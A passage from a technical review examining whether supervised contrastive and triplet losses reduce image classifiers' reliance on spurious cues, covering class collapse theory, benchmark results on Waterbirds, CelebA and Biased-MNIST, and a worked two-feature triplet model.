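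This cancellation needs a sizeable weight for every training example. The minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, avoids these weights by ignoring fluffiness. If $\mu$ is zero, it gives the subclass feature no weight, and a linear probe for the subclass does no better than chance. If $\mu$ is not zero, the feature keeps a small weight, which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Under these assumptions, the minimum-norm solution is therefore guaranteed to collapse on new examples, but other solutions that minimise the loss may not.

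Gradient descent can separate the subclasses before it reaches the collapsed solution. Xue and colleagues prove that it learns the subclass feature early in training if $\mu$ is large enough. A large $\mu$ gives both class averages a large component in the subclass direction, and the weights first align with the dominant direction of the class averages. In a simulation, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated at epoch 45, and the subclasses of each class merged later.

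Xue and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in a ResNet-18 trained with SupCon itself on CIFAR-100, whose 100 subclasses of object are grouped into 20 classes. They trained the network on the class labels and then used a linear probe to predict the subclasses of test images. Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while class accuracy kept rising. They have no proof of this unlearning, but they conjecture that it comes from the simplicity bias of gradient descent.

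The collapse on test images was incomplete. Xue and colleagues report a final subclass accuracy of 26.1% for supervised contrastive training on CIFAR-100. A representation that identified every broad class correctly but held no subclass information would reach only 20%, because each broad class has five subclasses.

### When the cue goes with the class

The theorem about the minimum-norm solution depends on balanced data. In Xue and colleagues' model, a fluffy animal is as likely to be a dog as a cat, so fluffiness does not help predict the class. In a dataset with a spurious correlation, the background does help, and a solution that uses it can have small weights.

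An invented example shows the difference. Take 100 training images, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, of which 95 have the usual background for their class. Each image has a bird entry of +0.1 or −0.1, a background entry of +1 or −1, and a noise entry of 1 that no other image shares. A linear model must output exactly +1 for every training waterbird and −1 for every training landbird, which is the two-class simplex. For waterbirds, the minimum-norm solution gives these contributions to the output:

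| Waterbird | Bird | Background | Noise | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image, on water | 0.165 | 0.744 | 0.091 | 1.000 |
| Training image, on land | 0.165 | −0.744 | 1.579 | 1.000 |
| New image, on water | 0.165 | 0.744 | 0 | 0.909 |
| New image, on land | 0.165 | −0.744 | 0 | −0.579 |

The embeddings of the training images have collapsed perfectly within each class, but the model classifies every new waterbird on land as a landbird. It fits the five training images with conflicting cues by memorising their noise, because large weights on five noise entries have a smaller combined norm than a large weight on the faint bird entry.

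If the backgrounds are evenly split, the same calculation gives the background no weight, and every new waterbird gets an output of 0.5. The 95% correlation would also do little harm if the core feature were stronger. With a bird entry as large as the background entry, a new waterbird on land would get 0.909. Training images collapse perfectly in all these cases, so we can't tell from their collapse which feature the model relies on.

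A deep network can memorise in more ways than a linear model can, as the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues presumably did with its few waterbirds on land. SupCon does not prevent memorising either. Graf and colleagues replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so that a network had to memorise those images. As the share of corrupted labels grew, the time needed to fit the training set rose much faster with SupCon than with cross-entropy, but the SupCon network could still fit it until about 80% of the labels were corrupted. Fitting a minority of 5% should be easy by comparison.

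Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, measured collapse directly on data with a spurious cue. They trained networks with cross-entropy on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own type of image corruption, but 5% of the images break this pattern. During the first 60 epochs, accuracy on cue-aligned images rose quickly and the classes tightened. The networks then fitted the cue-conflicting training images, but accuracy on new conflicting images stayed low. After 500 epochs the representation had still not collapsed, although it did collapse on the unbiased version of the dataset. Wang and colleagues think the early representation, organised around the cue, was too stable for a few conflicting images to change.

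A network may memorise individual training images in a small number of channels. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then zeroed up to three of the channels with the largest gradients or weights. This changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on the minority groups, but by about 2 points at most on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if these channels mainly stored individual training images.

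Memorising explains only part of that network's poor performance on the minority groups:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The gap between training and test accuracy is about 12 points for each minority group. But the network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water in its training set, so it was far from collapsing its classes. *FairDropout* (2025) describes a large gap of the same kind on CelebA.

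Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that collapse causes reliance on a cue. A class's average representation depends mostly on its largest group, so shrinking the class towards that average could bias the classifier against the smaller groups. To test this, they compared the spread within classes to the spread between class averages in ERM networks. The classes did not seem to collapse within the usual number of epochs on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments or MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, so the explanation failed. They describe earlier findings as mixed, with one study linking collapse to less biased representations and another finding that it made groups harder to separate.

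These experiments used cross-entropy, and SupCon might come closer to collapse on the same datasets, as it did on CIFAR-10. But stronger collapse of the training images wouldn't show whether the representations of new images depend on the background. Testing that requires comparing the representations of new images of the same class on different backgrounds.

### Classes of unequal size

Graf and colleagues' theorem assumes equally large classes. Nguyen and colleagues drop this assumption and prove for a broad family of contrastive losses, including InfoNCE, that each class still collapses to a point, but that the angles between these points depend on the class proportions. If one class is common enough and several others are equally rare, all the rare classes merge into a single point opposite the common one. For InfoNCE, this is guaranteed once the common class makes up 92.92% of the data,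 and it may happen earlier. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) also lists contrastive learning among the methods prone to this "minority collapse".

*A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier, 2026) reaches a similar result for SupCon at any temperature. Each class collapses to a point, and the similarity between two classes depends only on their sizes. The paper also shows that giving pairs from different classes a small positive weight in the loss can restore the regular simplex.

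Merging requires at least two rare classes, so it cannot happen on Waterbirds or CelebA. Nguyen and colleagues' result implies that with only two classes, the loss reaches its minimum only when the classes sit at opposite points, however unequal their sizes. Mildenberger and colleagues found a failure with one rare class, in which both classes stay near the same point. This failure therefore comes from how training proceeds, not from the minimum of the loss.

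This failure is easily mistaken for class collapse. Mildenberger and colleagues found that the average distance between images of the same class was close to zero, as in the ideal solution. But only about 50% of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, so the two classes were almost completely mixed. Across their datasets and methods, this neighbour measure explained 69% of the variation in linear-probe accuracy, while the distances within classes explained almost none. A test for collapse therefore has to compare distances between classes as well as within them.

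These results all concern class sizes, whereas a spurious correlation makes groups within a class unequal in size. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) describes the two problems as fundamentally different, although it draws parallels between them, since reweighting examples does little for either when a network is large enough to fit all its training data.

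### The cost of collapse

If collapse did carry over to new images, it would erase other differences within a class along with the spurious cue. The representation would no longer distinguish waterbirds on water from waterbirds on land, or gulls from pelicans. The loss receives only the class label, so it treats differences that someone wants to remove the same way as those a later task will need.

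Chen and colleagues prove that a collapsed representation transfers badly to subclasses. They train an encoder on broad classes, each made up of two subclasses, and freeze it. A simple classifier then averages the representations of labelled examples from each subclass and compares new examples with the two averages. A prediction counts as correct only if it makes the right subclass at least $\gamma$ times as probable as the wrong one, where $\gamma$ is greater than 1. If the encoder has collapsed its training examples, the error approaches 1, its maximum, as the number of examples grows.

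This happens because both averages come from the same point, so the classifier gives the two subclasses nearly equal probabilities and almost never reaches the required ratio. A classifier with an error of 1 on this measure could still be right about half the time if it chose the more probable subclass.

This seems to conflict with Xue and colleagues' proof that new examples need not collapse when the training examples do. The two results differ in how flexible the encoder is. Chen and colleagues use a generalisation bound, which extends a property of the training examples to new ones if the encoder is simple enough for the amount of data. Xue and colleagues' counterexample has enough spare dimensions for the encoder to treat each training example separately.

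The bound is also uninformative unless each subclass has more than 600,000 training images, even under the most favourable assumptions, when representations have 128 dimensions, as in the projection network of Khosla and colleagues. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so it cannot show that the background disappears from the representations of new images when the dataset is this small.

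Adding a self-supervised term to the loss can prevent collapse, because the term pushes apart images of the same class. Xue and colleagues raised subclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 26.1% to 41.4% with a weight of 0.2 on this term. Lee and colleagues work out the optimal arrangement of embeddings for such mixed losses when classes have equal size and there are enough dimensions. All pairs within a class have the same similarity, all pairs from different classes share another, and the weight of the self-supervised term controls the difference between the two. For two classes of two images each, the arrangement ranges from a pair of opposite points to a tetrahedron.

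Spreading a class out does not determine which features its representation encodes. In Lee and colleagues' ideal arrangement, a gull on water is equally close to a gull on land and a pelican on water. Chen and colleagues note that with their version of SupCon, which also spreads classes out, swapping the positions of two images of the same class leaves the loss unchanged if the encoder can place images freely. The loss is therefore the same whether a waterbird's nearest neighbors within its class share its species, its background or neither.

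## Do the standard losses, used as they are, reduce reliance on a spurious cue?

The theory doesn't settle which features a SupCon network will encode, so the question needs experiments on data with a known spurious cue. Few papers directly compare cross-entropy with a contrastive loss whose pairs depend on class labels alone. In those that do, SupCon and its close variants ranged from no better than cross-entropy to moderately better. Two of these papers also examined the learned representation, and both found that it still encoded the cue.

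### Waterbirds and CelebA

Zhang and colleagues developed Correct-N-Contrast, a method that chooses pairs by class and by an estimate of the cue. For comparison, they trained a version that chose positives and negatives by class alone, as SupCon does. This version presumably shares the settings of their main experiments, in which a ResNet-50 starts from ImageNet weights and the training loss is a weighted sum of contrastive loss (three quarters) and cross-entropy (one quarter).

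| Dataset | ERM, worst group | SupCon, worst group | ERM, average | SupCon, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 62.3% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 61.5% | 94.9% | 90.4% |

On Waterbirds, the two worst-group accuracies are practically the same, given that SupCon's had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs. On CelebA, SupCon's worst-group accuracy was 14 points higher, far more than the variation between runs.

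The contrastive loss may not account for all of that gain. Zhang and colleagues build each batch with as many negatives as positives. With two classes, this gives blond and dark hair equal weight, even in the cross-entropy term, although only about one in seven CelebA training images shows blond hair. A network trained on such batches will predict "blond" more readily, which should raise accuracy on blond men and lower average accuracy. Average accuracy did fall by 4.5 points. The comparison doesn't include an ERM network trained on balanced batches, which would show how much of the gain remains without the contrastive loss.

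The origin of the ERM figures is also unclear. The appendix attributes them to an earlier paper by Liu and colleagues, but the main table doesn't mark them as taken from that paper. If they were, the ERM and SupCon networks may differ in more than the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much information the representation holds about the cue. They fitted a linear probe, here a logistic regression, to predict the cue value $a$ from the representation $z$ of each test image. From its predictions they computed

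$$\hat I(A;Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z}\sum_{a} p(a \mid z)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid z)}{p(a)}$$

Here $|Z|$ is the number of test images, $p(a)$ is the share of them with cue value $a$, and $p(a \mid z)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to $a$ for one image. This estimate of mutual information is zero if the classifier can only repeat the overall shares, and it grows as its predictions become more confident.

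On Waterbirds, the SupCon network's value was 0.48, out of a maximum of log 2, or 0.69. The class can't account for this, because background and class are unrelated in the test set. Overfitting by the logistic regression is also unlikely to explain it, since the same procedure gave only 0.002 for Correct-N-Contrast.

On CelebA, the SupCon network's value was 0.32 for gender and 0.23 for hair colour, which it was trained to predict. Some of the gender information could come from hair colour, because the two remain correlated in the test images.

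### Coloured digits and faces

Barbano and colleagues tested how the strength of the correlation affects the result. They trained a small convolutional network on Biased-MNIST from random weights, using only a contrastive loss, and then trained a linear classifier on its representations. They tested two losses: ε-SupCon, which is SupCon with an adjustable margin, and ε-SupInfoNCE, which drops the requirement that all positives be equally similar to the anchor. The accuracies below are for test images whose background colour is unrelated to the digit.

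| ρ in training | Cue-conflicting training images | Cross-entropy | ε-SupCon | ε-SupInfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 60 | 11.8% | 24.4% | 33.2% |
| 0.997 | about 180 | 62.5% | 74.4% | 73.9% |
| 0.995 | about 300 | 79.5% | 84.1% | 83.7% |
| 0.99 | about 600 | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.2% |

The contrastive losses did clearly better at the strongest correlations, but their advantage had almost vanished once the correlation fell to ρ = 0.99. Higher accuracy was still possible at ρ = 0.99, since adding FairKL, a penalty that uses the colour of each image, raised the accuracy of ε-SupInfoNCE to 97.9%.

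Barbano and colleagues took the cross-entropy figures from a 2021 paper by Hong and Yang, and such figures vary a good deal between papers. At ρ = 0.997, the ordinary network in the paper that introduced Biased-MNIST scored 33.4%, 29 points below Hong and Yang's result, while the apparent benefit of the contrastive losses is only about 12 points. The two papers agree much better at ρ = 0.999, with 10.4% and 11.8%, so the improvement there is more reliable. Even so, the better of the two contrastive networks misclassified about two thirds of the digits.

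Barbano and colleagues plotted the similarity between anchors and their positives at ρ = 0.999. With ε-SupCon, positives of the anchor's own colour mostly had a similarity close to 1, while positives of another colour clustered around 0. The embeddings of the same digit on different backgrounds were therefore roughly orthogonal, although the loss reaches its minimum only if they coincide. ε-SupInfoNCE gave a wider spread, with more of the different-colour positives close to the anchor.

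They suspect that SupCon's extra requirement does harm here. Almost all positives share the anchor's colour, so training can largely meet the requirement that positives be equally similar by aligning those and neglecting the few others. The accuracies only modestly support this explanation. ε-SupInfoNCE was nine points ahead at ρ = 0.999, but each result there had a standard deviation of more than three points, and it had no advantage at the other values of ρ.

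Barbano and colleagues saw no gain from their contrastive loss without FairKL on bFFHQ, a set of face photographs. The network has to tell younger people from older ones, and the spurious cue is gender. In all but 0.5% of the training images, the women are young and the men are older. The loss scored 54.8%, against 56.9% for an ordinary network in an earlier paper, but the difference is smaller than the ordinary network's standard deviation of 2.7 points.

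### Using a contrastive loss to find the cue

In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) started from the supervised contrastive loss to train a helper network that relies on the cue. They assumed that networks learn the cue before the core features, so a network trained to favour whatever is easy to learn should place images with the same cue close together. They could then find cue-conflicting images without cue labels.

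For each training image, SelecMix uses the helper to pick a partner from the same batch, either the least similar image of the same class or the most similar image of another class. Since most images are cue-aligned, a partner chosen this way probably conflicts with the cue. SelecMix then blends the two images pixel by pixel, gives the partner at least half the weight, and labels the blend with the partner's class. The main network trains on these blends with cross-entropy.

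Hwang and colleagues checked their assumption by tracking the similarity between pairs of training images during SupCon training. They used Colored MNIST with ten colours, bFFHQ, and Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the cue is the type of image corruption. Early in training, the images clustered by cue. Later, same-class images with different cues moved closer together, and images of different classes with the same cue moved apart.

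Hwang and colleagues evaluated the helper on how well it reveals the cue, so their results don't show whether a SupCon classifier relied on the cue less by the end of training. The curves look encouraging for SupCon and resemble the rise and fall of subclass information that Xue and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100, but they describe training images, and the network may have memorised the few that conflict with the cue.

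For SelecMix, the fading was a problem. When they trained the helper in advance with SupCon, the main network's accuracy varied widely with the number of epochs the helper had received. They therefore changed the loss to

$$L = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \hat q_p^{\,0.7} \log q_p$$

where $q_p$ is a positive's share as in SupCon, and $\hat q_p$ has the same value but counts as a constant when computing the gradient. The extra factor gives more weight to positives that are already close to the anchor. In the invented batch used earlier to compare the two forms of SupCon, the waterbird on water had a share of 0.950 and the waterbird on land 0.002. With the new factor, the term for the bird on land would have only about 1.5% of the weight of the other. The helper's embeddings then stayed organised by the cue throughout training.

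The method worked well on the three datasets. With 0.5% cue-conflicting images in training, it raised accuracy as follows:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | With SelecMix |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 35.7% | 70.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 23.3% | 38.1% |
| bFFHQ | 56.2% | 71.6% |

Both columns give the best test accuracy reached during training, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. In a separate experiment on Corrupted CIFAR-10, choosing partners with the helper gave 43.7%, about the same as choosing them with the true cue labels (43.4%).

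The helper found the cue less reliably in photographs of faces than in synthetic images. A linear classifier trained on its embeddings identified the cue with 87% to 95% accuracy on a synthetic dataset, depending on the share of cue-conflicting images, but with 59% accuracy on bFFHQ, a face dataset. On UTKFace, another face dataset, SelecMix improved on the ordinary network by 0.1 to 2.9 points. Hwang and colleagues warn that their main datasets are constructed in a way that makes the cue easy to learn, and that the method could increase reliance on a cue that is harder to learn.

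### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly propose modified losses, and their comparisons often leave out the unmodified one. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (Deng and Yang, 2025) reports a 22.9% improvement over "original contrastive loss functions" on Biased-MNIST. That number matches the gap between its proposed loss (90.4%) and BiasCon (67.5%) at ρ = 0.9997. However, BiasCon is a modified loss too, and it uses cue labels to choose positives. None of the paper's tables for data with a known cue includes plain SupCon.

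Their loss scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than SupCon on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These datasets have no designated spurious cue, so the results provide little evidence about reliance on one.

Deng and Yang also argue that SupCon encourages shortcuts, and they test this by measuring a self-supervised loss on trained networks. The loss is high when two altered copies of the same image are no closer to each other than to other images. On the CIFAR-10 training images, it was 8.95 for SupCon and 6.40 for their own method, but on ImageNet the two values were almost the same. SupCon would produce a high value even if it had learned only core features, because it pulls all images of a class together and so leaves the two copies little closer to each other than to the rest of their class.

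*SpurCon* (2026) tests a weighted supervised contrastive loss on Waterbirds and two medical datasets, and reports much better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods. It compares the loss with two forms of logistic regression and three existing methods for spurious correlations, but not with unweighted SupCon, so the results don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the contrastive loss. On ISIC 2020, a medical dataset of skin images, plain logistic regression had a higher average accuracy than *SpurCon* but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

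### The triplet loss

Controlled tests of the ordinary triplet loss are even scarcer. The closest evidence concerns Contrastive Input Morphing, a method by Taghanaki and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues included in their comparisons. It chooses triplets by class alone and applies the triplet loss to images instead of representations. A network transforms each image so that it resembles an image of the same class more closely than an image of another class, as measured by brightness, contrast and structure. A classifier then learns from the transformed images.

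Zhang and colleagues tested the triplet method on their coloured digits, with five classes and five colours. In training, 99.5% of the images had the colour assigned to their class, while the test images had random colours. A classifier that followed colour alone would score 20% on the test images, and ERM scored 20.1%. The triplet method scored 36.8%, so it had learned something about digits, but its worst-group accuracy was 0%, the same as ERM's.

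The method looks much better on the other datasets, where its original paper reports worst-group accuracies of 77.2% on Waterbirds and 83.6% on CelebA. Those figures depend on an information bottleneck, an added term that limits how much the representation can retain about the input, so one can't attribute them to the triplet loss. The version that failed on the digits included the same term.

The triplet loss is most common in person re-identification and face recognition, but the usual scores in those fields don't show whether it reduces reliance on a spurious cue. If each pedestrian wears the same clothes in every photograph, no positive pair differs in clothing, and a network that recognises coats can score as well as one that recognises people. Telling the two networks apart requires photographs of the same person in different clothes. Demographic differences in face recognition raise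 another difficulty. A person's demographic group normally stays the same across their photographs, so it can't conflict with their identity the way a land background conflicts with the label "waterbird".

Domain generalisation, which trains a classifier on several sources of data and tests it on a new one, is also a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues point out that features specific to a source generally don't correlate with the class in its standard benchmarks. A method can therefore do well on them without being tested on a spurious cue that predicts the label.

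### Why the results differ

Correlation strength explains the trend within Biased-MNIST but not the differences between datasets. When 0.5% of the images conflicted with the cue, ordinary networks scored 79.5% on Biased-MNIST, 35.7% on Hwang and colleagues' Colored MNIST and 23.3% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. These experiments used different networks, and the objects in CIFAR-10 are much harder to recognise than digits.

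The number of cue-conflicting images doesn't fully explain the results either. Waterbirds has about 240, close to the 300 in Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.995, where ε-SupCon scored 84.1%. Part of the gap between that score and the 62.3% on Waterbirds arises because the Biased-MNIST score is an average over all combinations of digit and colour, while the Waterbirds score is for the worst group alone. Birds are also harder to learn than digits. The smallest group in CelebA is about 25 times as large as the smallest in Waterbirds, which may have helped SupCon on CelebA.

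Rare images are a particular problem for contrastive losses, which compare images only within a batch. Barbano and colleagues used batches of 256. At ρ = 0.999, about 77% of randomly drawn batches contain no cue-conflicting image, so every positive has the same background colour as its anchor. At ρ = 0.99, about 8% of batches contain none.

Pretraining could also matter, though neither paper varied it separately. Zhang and colleagues started with ImageNet features and trained on Waterbirds for five epochs, while Barbano and colleagues started with random weights and trained for 80. A pretrained network already represents both birds and backgrounds, and ERM and SupCon may produce similar results because neither changes it much. Five epochs might also be too few to get past the early phase in which images cluster by cue.

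The two papers also differ in their use of cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues included it in the training loss, where it can directly reward the network for using the background. They also found that fine-tuning the whole network with cross-entropy after contrastive training undid the benefit of Correct-N-Contrast. Barbano and colleagues trained the encoder without cross-entropy and report no benefit from adding a small amount. Neither paper's main set-up includes the projection network of the standard SupCon recipe, so neither tests that recipe exactly. Both groups found that adding a projection network lowered the accuracy of their modified methods.

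When the cue is a colour, image augmentation may have a larger effect than any other factor. Deng and Yang describe an augmentation that randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue in 80% of cases and turns 20% of images grey, so the background colour predicts the digit less reliably. In their runs, BiasCon scored 92.8% on Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.999. Barbano and colleagues combined BiasCon with cross-entropy, left out the colour changes and the extra sampling of cue-conflicting images, and got 15.1%.

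## Why can a cue survive when it appears in both positives and negatives?

In Waterbirds, water appears behind birds of both classes, so an anchor on water shares its background with some positives and some negatives. The background cancels out of a contrastive loss only if it is equally common in both sets. When 95% of each class has its usual background, most comparisons favour a network that encodes the background. The network may be able to satisfy the remaining few by encoding the core feature more strongly than the background, without discarding the background.

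### A model with two features

An invented model makes the argument exact. Each example has a core feature $c$, which equals the class, and a cue $s$. Both are +1 or −1. The encoder has one adjustable weight for each:

$$f(x) = (w_c\,c,\; w_s\,s)$$

A difference in the core feature adds $4w_c^2$ to the squared distance between two examples, and a difference in the cue adds $4w_s^2$. The positive always has the anchor's core feature and the negative never does, so the triplet loss with margin $m$ is

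$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - 4w_c^2 + 4w_s^2(\delta_p - \delta_n)\right)$$

where $\delta_p$ is 1 if the positive's cue differs from the anchor's and 0 if it doesn't, and $\delta_n$ is the same for the negative. This gives four types of triplet. The examples below are for a waterbird on water, and the last column gives each type's share of random triplets when two balanced classes each have their usual cue 95% of the time.

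| Anchor shares its cue with | Positive | Negative | Loss, if above zero | Effect on $w_s$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The positive only | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land | $m - 4w_c^2 - 4w_s^2$ | Increases it | 85.75% |
| The negative only | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | $m - 4w_c^2 + 4w_s^2$ | Decreases it | 4.75% |
| Both | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | $m - 4w_c^2$ | None | 4.75% |
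| Neither | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | $m - 4w_c^2$ | None | 4.75% |

We call the triplets in the top row rewarding and those in the second row penalising. In the other two types, the cue adds the same amount to both distances or nothing to either, so it cancels and $w_s$ gets no gradient.

The shares follow from the probability $\rho$ that an example has the usual cue for its class. If the anchor is cue-aligned, a rewarding triplet needs a cue-aligned positive and a cue-aligned negative, which has probability $\rho^2$. If the anchor is cue-conflicting, both others must be cue-conflicting too, with probability $(1-\rho)^2$. Weighting the two cases by how common each anchor is gives

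$$P(\text{rewarding}) = \rho^3 + (1-\rho)^3 = 1 - 3\rho(1-\rho)$$

$$P(\text{penalising}) = \rho(1-\rho)^2 + (1-\rho)\rho^2 = \rho(1-\rho)$$

At $\rho = 0.95$ these are 0.8575 and 0.0475. The two neutral types also have probability $\rho(1-\rho)$ each, which makes 9.5% together. The net push on the cue is the difference between rewarding and penalising triplets:

$$1 - 4\rho(1-\rho) = (2\rho-1)^2$$

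Early in training, before any triplet meets the margin, the average loss is $m - 4w_c^2 - 4(2\rho-1)^2w_s^2$. Relative to its current size, the cue's weight therefore grows 81% as fast as the core feature's at $\rho = 0.95$ and 25% as fast at $\rho = 0.75$. At $\rho = 0.5$ it does not grow. At $\rho = 1$ every triplet rewards the cue, so the cue and the core feature affect the loss identically.

The push changes direction later. Rewarding triplets meet the margin first, because both features add to the distance from the negative. Penalising triplets meet it last, and while they are the only ones left, training shrinks the cue. It stops when they too have a loss of zero:

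$$4w_c^2 - 4w_s^2 \geq m$$

This condition limits $w_s$ but doesn't require it to be zero. Suppose the cue starts stronger, with $w_s = 0.3$ and $w_c = 0.1$, and the margin is 1. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $w_s$ rises to about 0.47 and then falls. The loss reaches zero at $w_c \approx 0.58$ and $w_s \approx 0.30$, so the cue ends with almost the same weight it started with. Hwang and colleagues saw a similar sequence with SupCon.

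Some slack remains even when the vectors have a fixed length of 1, as in FaceNet. With $w_c^2 + w_s^2 = 1$ and FaceNet's margin of 0.2, the cue can account for up to 47.5% of the squared length at zero loss. SupCon is stricter because it reaches its minimum only when all positives coincide, which in this model means $w_s = 0$.

SupCon can still favor the cue before training reaches that minimum. In *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) prove that the SupCon loss falls as a representation gains information about a sensitive attribute such as gender. They assume a simplified dataset in which each class is correlated with a different value of the attribute, and all these correlations are equally strong. The result can't extend to the minimum, because Graf and colleagues' theorem shows that all examples of a class have identical representations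 there. It applies earlier in training, when the network can lower the loss by learning either feature.

### Shared across classes, within comparisons or by all the data

The phrase "the cue appears in both positives and negatives" can describe three different situations, and they have different consequences for new images.

| Where the cue appears | Example | Push on the cue in the triplet model | Likely effect on new images |
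|---|---|---|---|
| In both classes, but mostly in one | Water behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds | Upwards at first, then downwards until the margin is met | Errors on cue-conflicting images |
| At the same value throughout each comparison | One triplet entirely on water, the next entirely on land | None | Depends on the cue's earlier weight and on the final classifier |
| At the same value in every training image | The same watermark on every photograph | None | A common shift when the watermark is missing |

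The top row describes Waterbirds with random triplets. In the second row, the background still varies across the dataset and may still correlate with class, but no triplet compares different backgrounds. Training with this version of the triplet loss therefore neither adds the cue to the representation nor removes it. A network that starts from ImageNet weights already represents backgrounds, and these comparisons would not change that.

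A watermark on every training image is constant, so it can't be spuriously correlated with the label, but it can still cause errors. In the two-feature model, a cue fixed at $s = +1$ adds the same amount to every representation, and the final classifier can adjust its threshold to offset that amount. If new images have $s = -1$, their representations all shift by $2w_s$ in the same direction, which may lead the classifier to give borderline images from both classes the same label. Neither the training loss nor a linear probe fitted to the training images can detect this problem, because every training image has the watermark.

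### A satisfied margin can leave the cue in place

Barbano and colleagues describe the surviving cue by how it orders distances. Write $d$ for the distance from the anchor, with a superscript + for a positive and − for a negative, and add "same" or "diff" for an example that does or doesn't share the anchor's cue. Their worst case is

$$d^{+}_{\text{same}} < d^{+}_{\text{diff}} \leq d^{-}_{\text{same}} - \epsilon < d^{-}_{\text{diff}} - \epsilon$$

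for all positives and negatives. Every positive is closer than every negative by at least the margin $\epsilon$, so the contrastive condition holds. Yet within the positives, and again within the negatives, examples with the anchor's cue are closer than the rest.

The two-feature model produces this ordering. Its four squared distances are $0$, $4w_s^2$, $4w_c^2$ and $4w_c^2 + 4w_s^2$. With the final weights from the worked example, they are 0, 0.35, 1.35 and 1.70, and the gap between the second and third equals the margin of 1. Any zero-loss solution with a non-zero $w_s$ has the same order.

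Barbano and colleagues say that any loss based on InfoNCE can fail this way, including SupCon. However, SupCon's extra condition rules out the ordering at the exact minimum on the training images. A SupCon network can still show the ordering on new images, or before it reaches that minimum, as theirs did on Biased-MNIST. They also allow for a partial ordering, in which the cue brings only some examples closer.

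When vectors have length 1, a larger margin $m$ lowers the limit on the cue. In the two-feature model, the cue can make up at most $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{8}$ of the squared length. This limit reaches zero only at $m = 4$, the largest possible squared distance, where each class must collapse to a point.

### What an ideal InfoNCE solution keeps

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that minimizing InfoNCE does not determine which features survive, even though the loss has no cut-off at which a comparison stops contributing. They study feature suppression, in which a network encodes some predictive features and discards others.

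An encoder can be said to suppress the background if images on water and images on land have the same distribution of representations, and to distinguish it if the two distributions don't overlap at all. Many encoders do neither, because their two distributions differ but still overlap.

The proof assumes that every image is generated from several independent features, each a random point spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding. The positive is an altered copy of the anchor that preserves these features, and the number of negatives grows without limit. Apart from a constant, the InfoNCE loss then becomes

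$$L = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

The first term measures alignment and is lowest when both copies of an image have the same representation. The second measures uniformity and is lowest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere.

An encoder that outputs only the background feature minimises both terms, because two copies of an image have the same background, so their outputs coincide, and the backgrounds are already spread evenly. An encoder that outputs only the bird feature does equally well for the same reasons. The loss therefore has one ideal solution that suppresses the background and another that suppresses the bird, which is Robinson and colleagues' first proposition.

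This doesn't describe Waterbirds directly, since the features are independent and the loss uses no class labels. But it shows that reaching the minimum of InfoNCE needn't produce the desired features, so something else, such as the training algorithm, must determine which features the model learns. For their linear model with a self-supervised loss, Xue and colleagues proved that the solution with the smallest weights suppresses class-relevant features when the embedding has too few dimensions or when augmentation preserves irrelevant features better than relevant ones. In the second case, extra dimensions don't help.

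Robinson and colleagues' second proposition covers comparisons in which the anchor, the positive and all negatives share the same value of some feature, such as the background, though that value can change between comparisons. Under the same assumptions, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses the shared feature. The proof handles each background separately. Among images on water, the loss is lowest only if their representations cover the sphere evenly, and the same is true among images on land. Representations are then distributed uniformly for both backgrounds, so a representation alone gives no information about the background.

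*Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) restates the second proposition and attributes feature suppression to the uniformity term.

### Why the triplet model gives a different answer

In the two-feature triplet model, a cue that has the same value in the anchor, positive and negative gets no gradient, yet InfoNCE's ideal solution discards it. The results differ because their assumptions differ in three ways.

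One factor is whether embeddings are restricted to the unit sphere. The original model has a separate, unlimited coordinate for each feature, so encoding the cue takes no capacity from the core feature. If vectors have length 1, squared length used for the cue is unavailable to the core feature. The loss for a triplet with equal cues is then $m - 4(1 - w_s^2)$, so reducing $w_s$ lowers it.

The second is unlimited negatives combined with a loss that has no cut-off. With a margin of 0.2, the triplet loss above reaches zero while the cue still takes up 95% of the squared length, whereas InfoNCE with unlimited negatives keeps improving until the representations fill the sphere.

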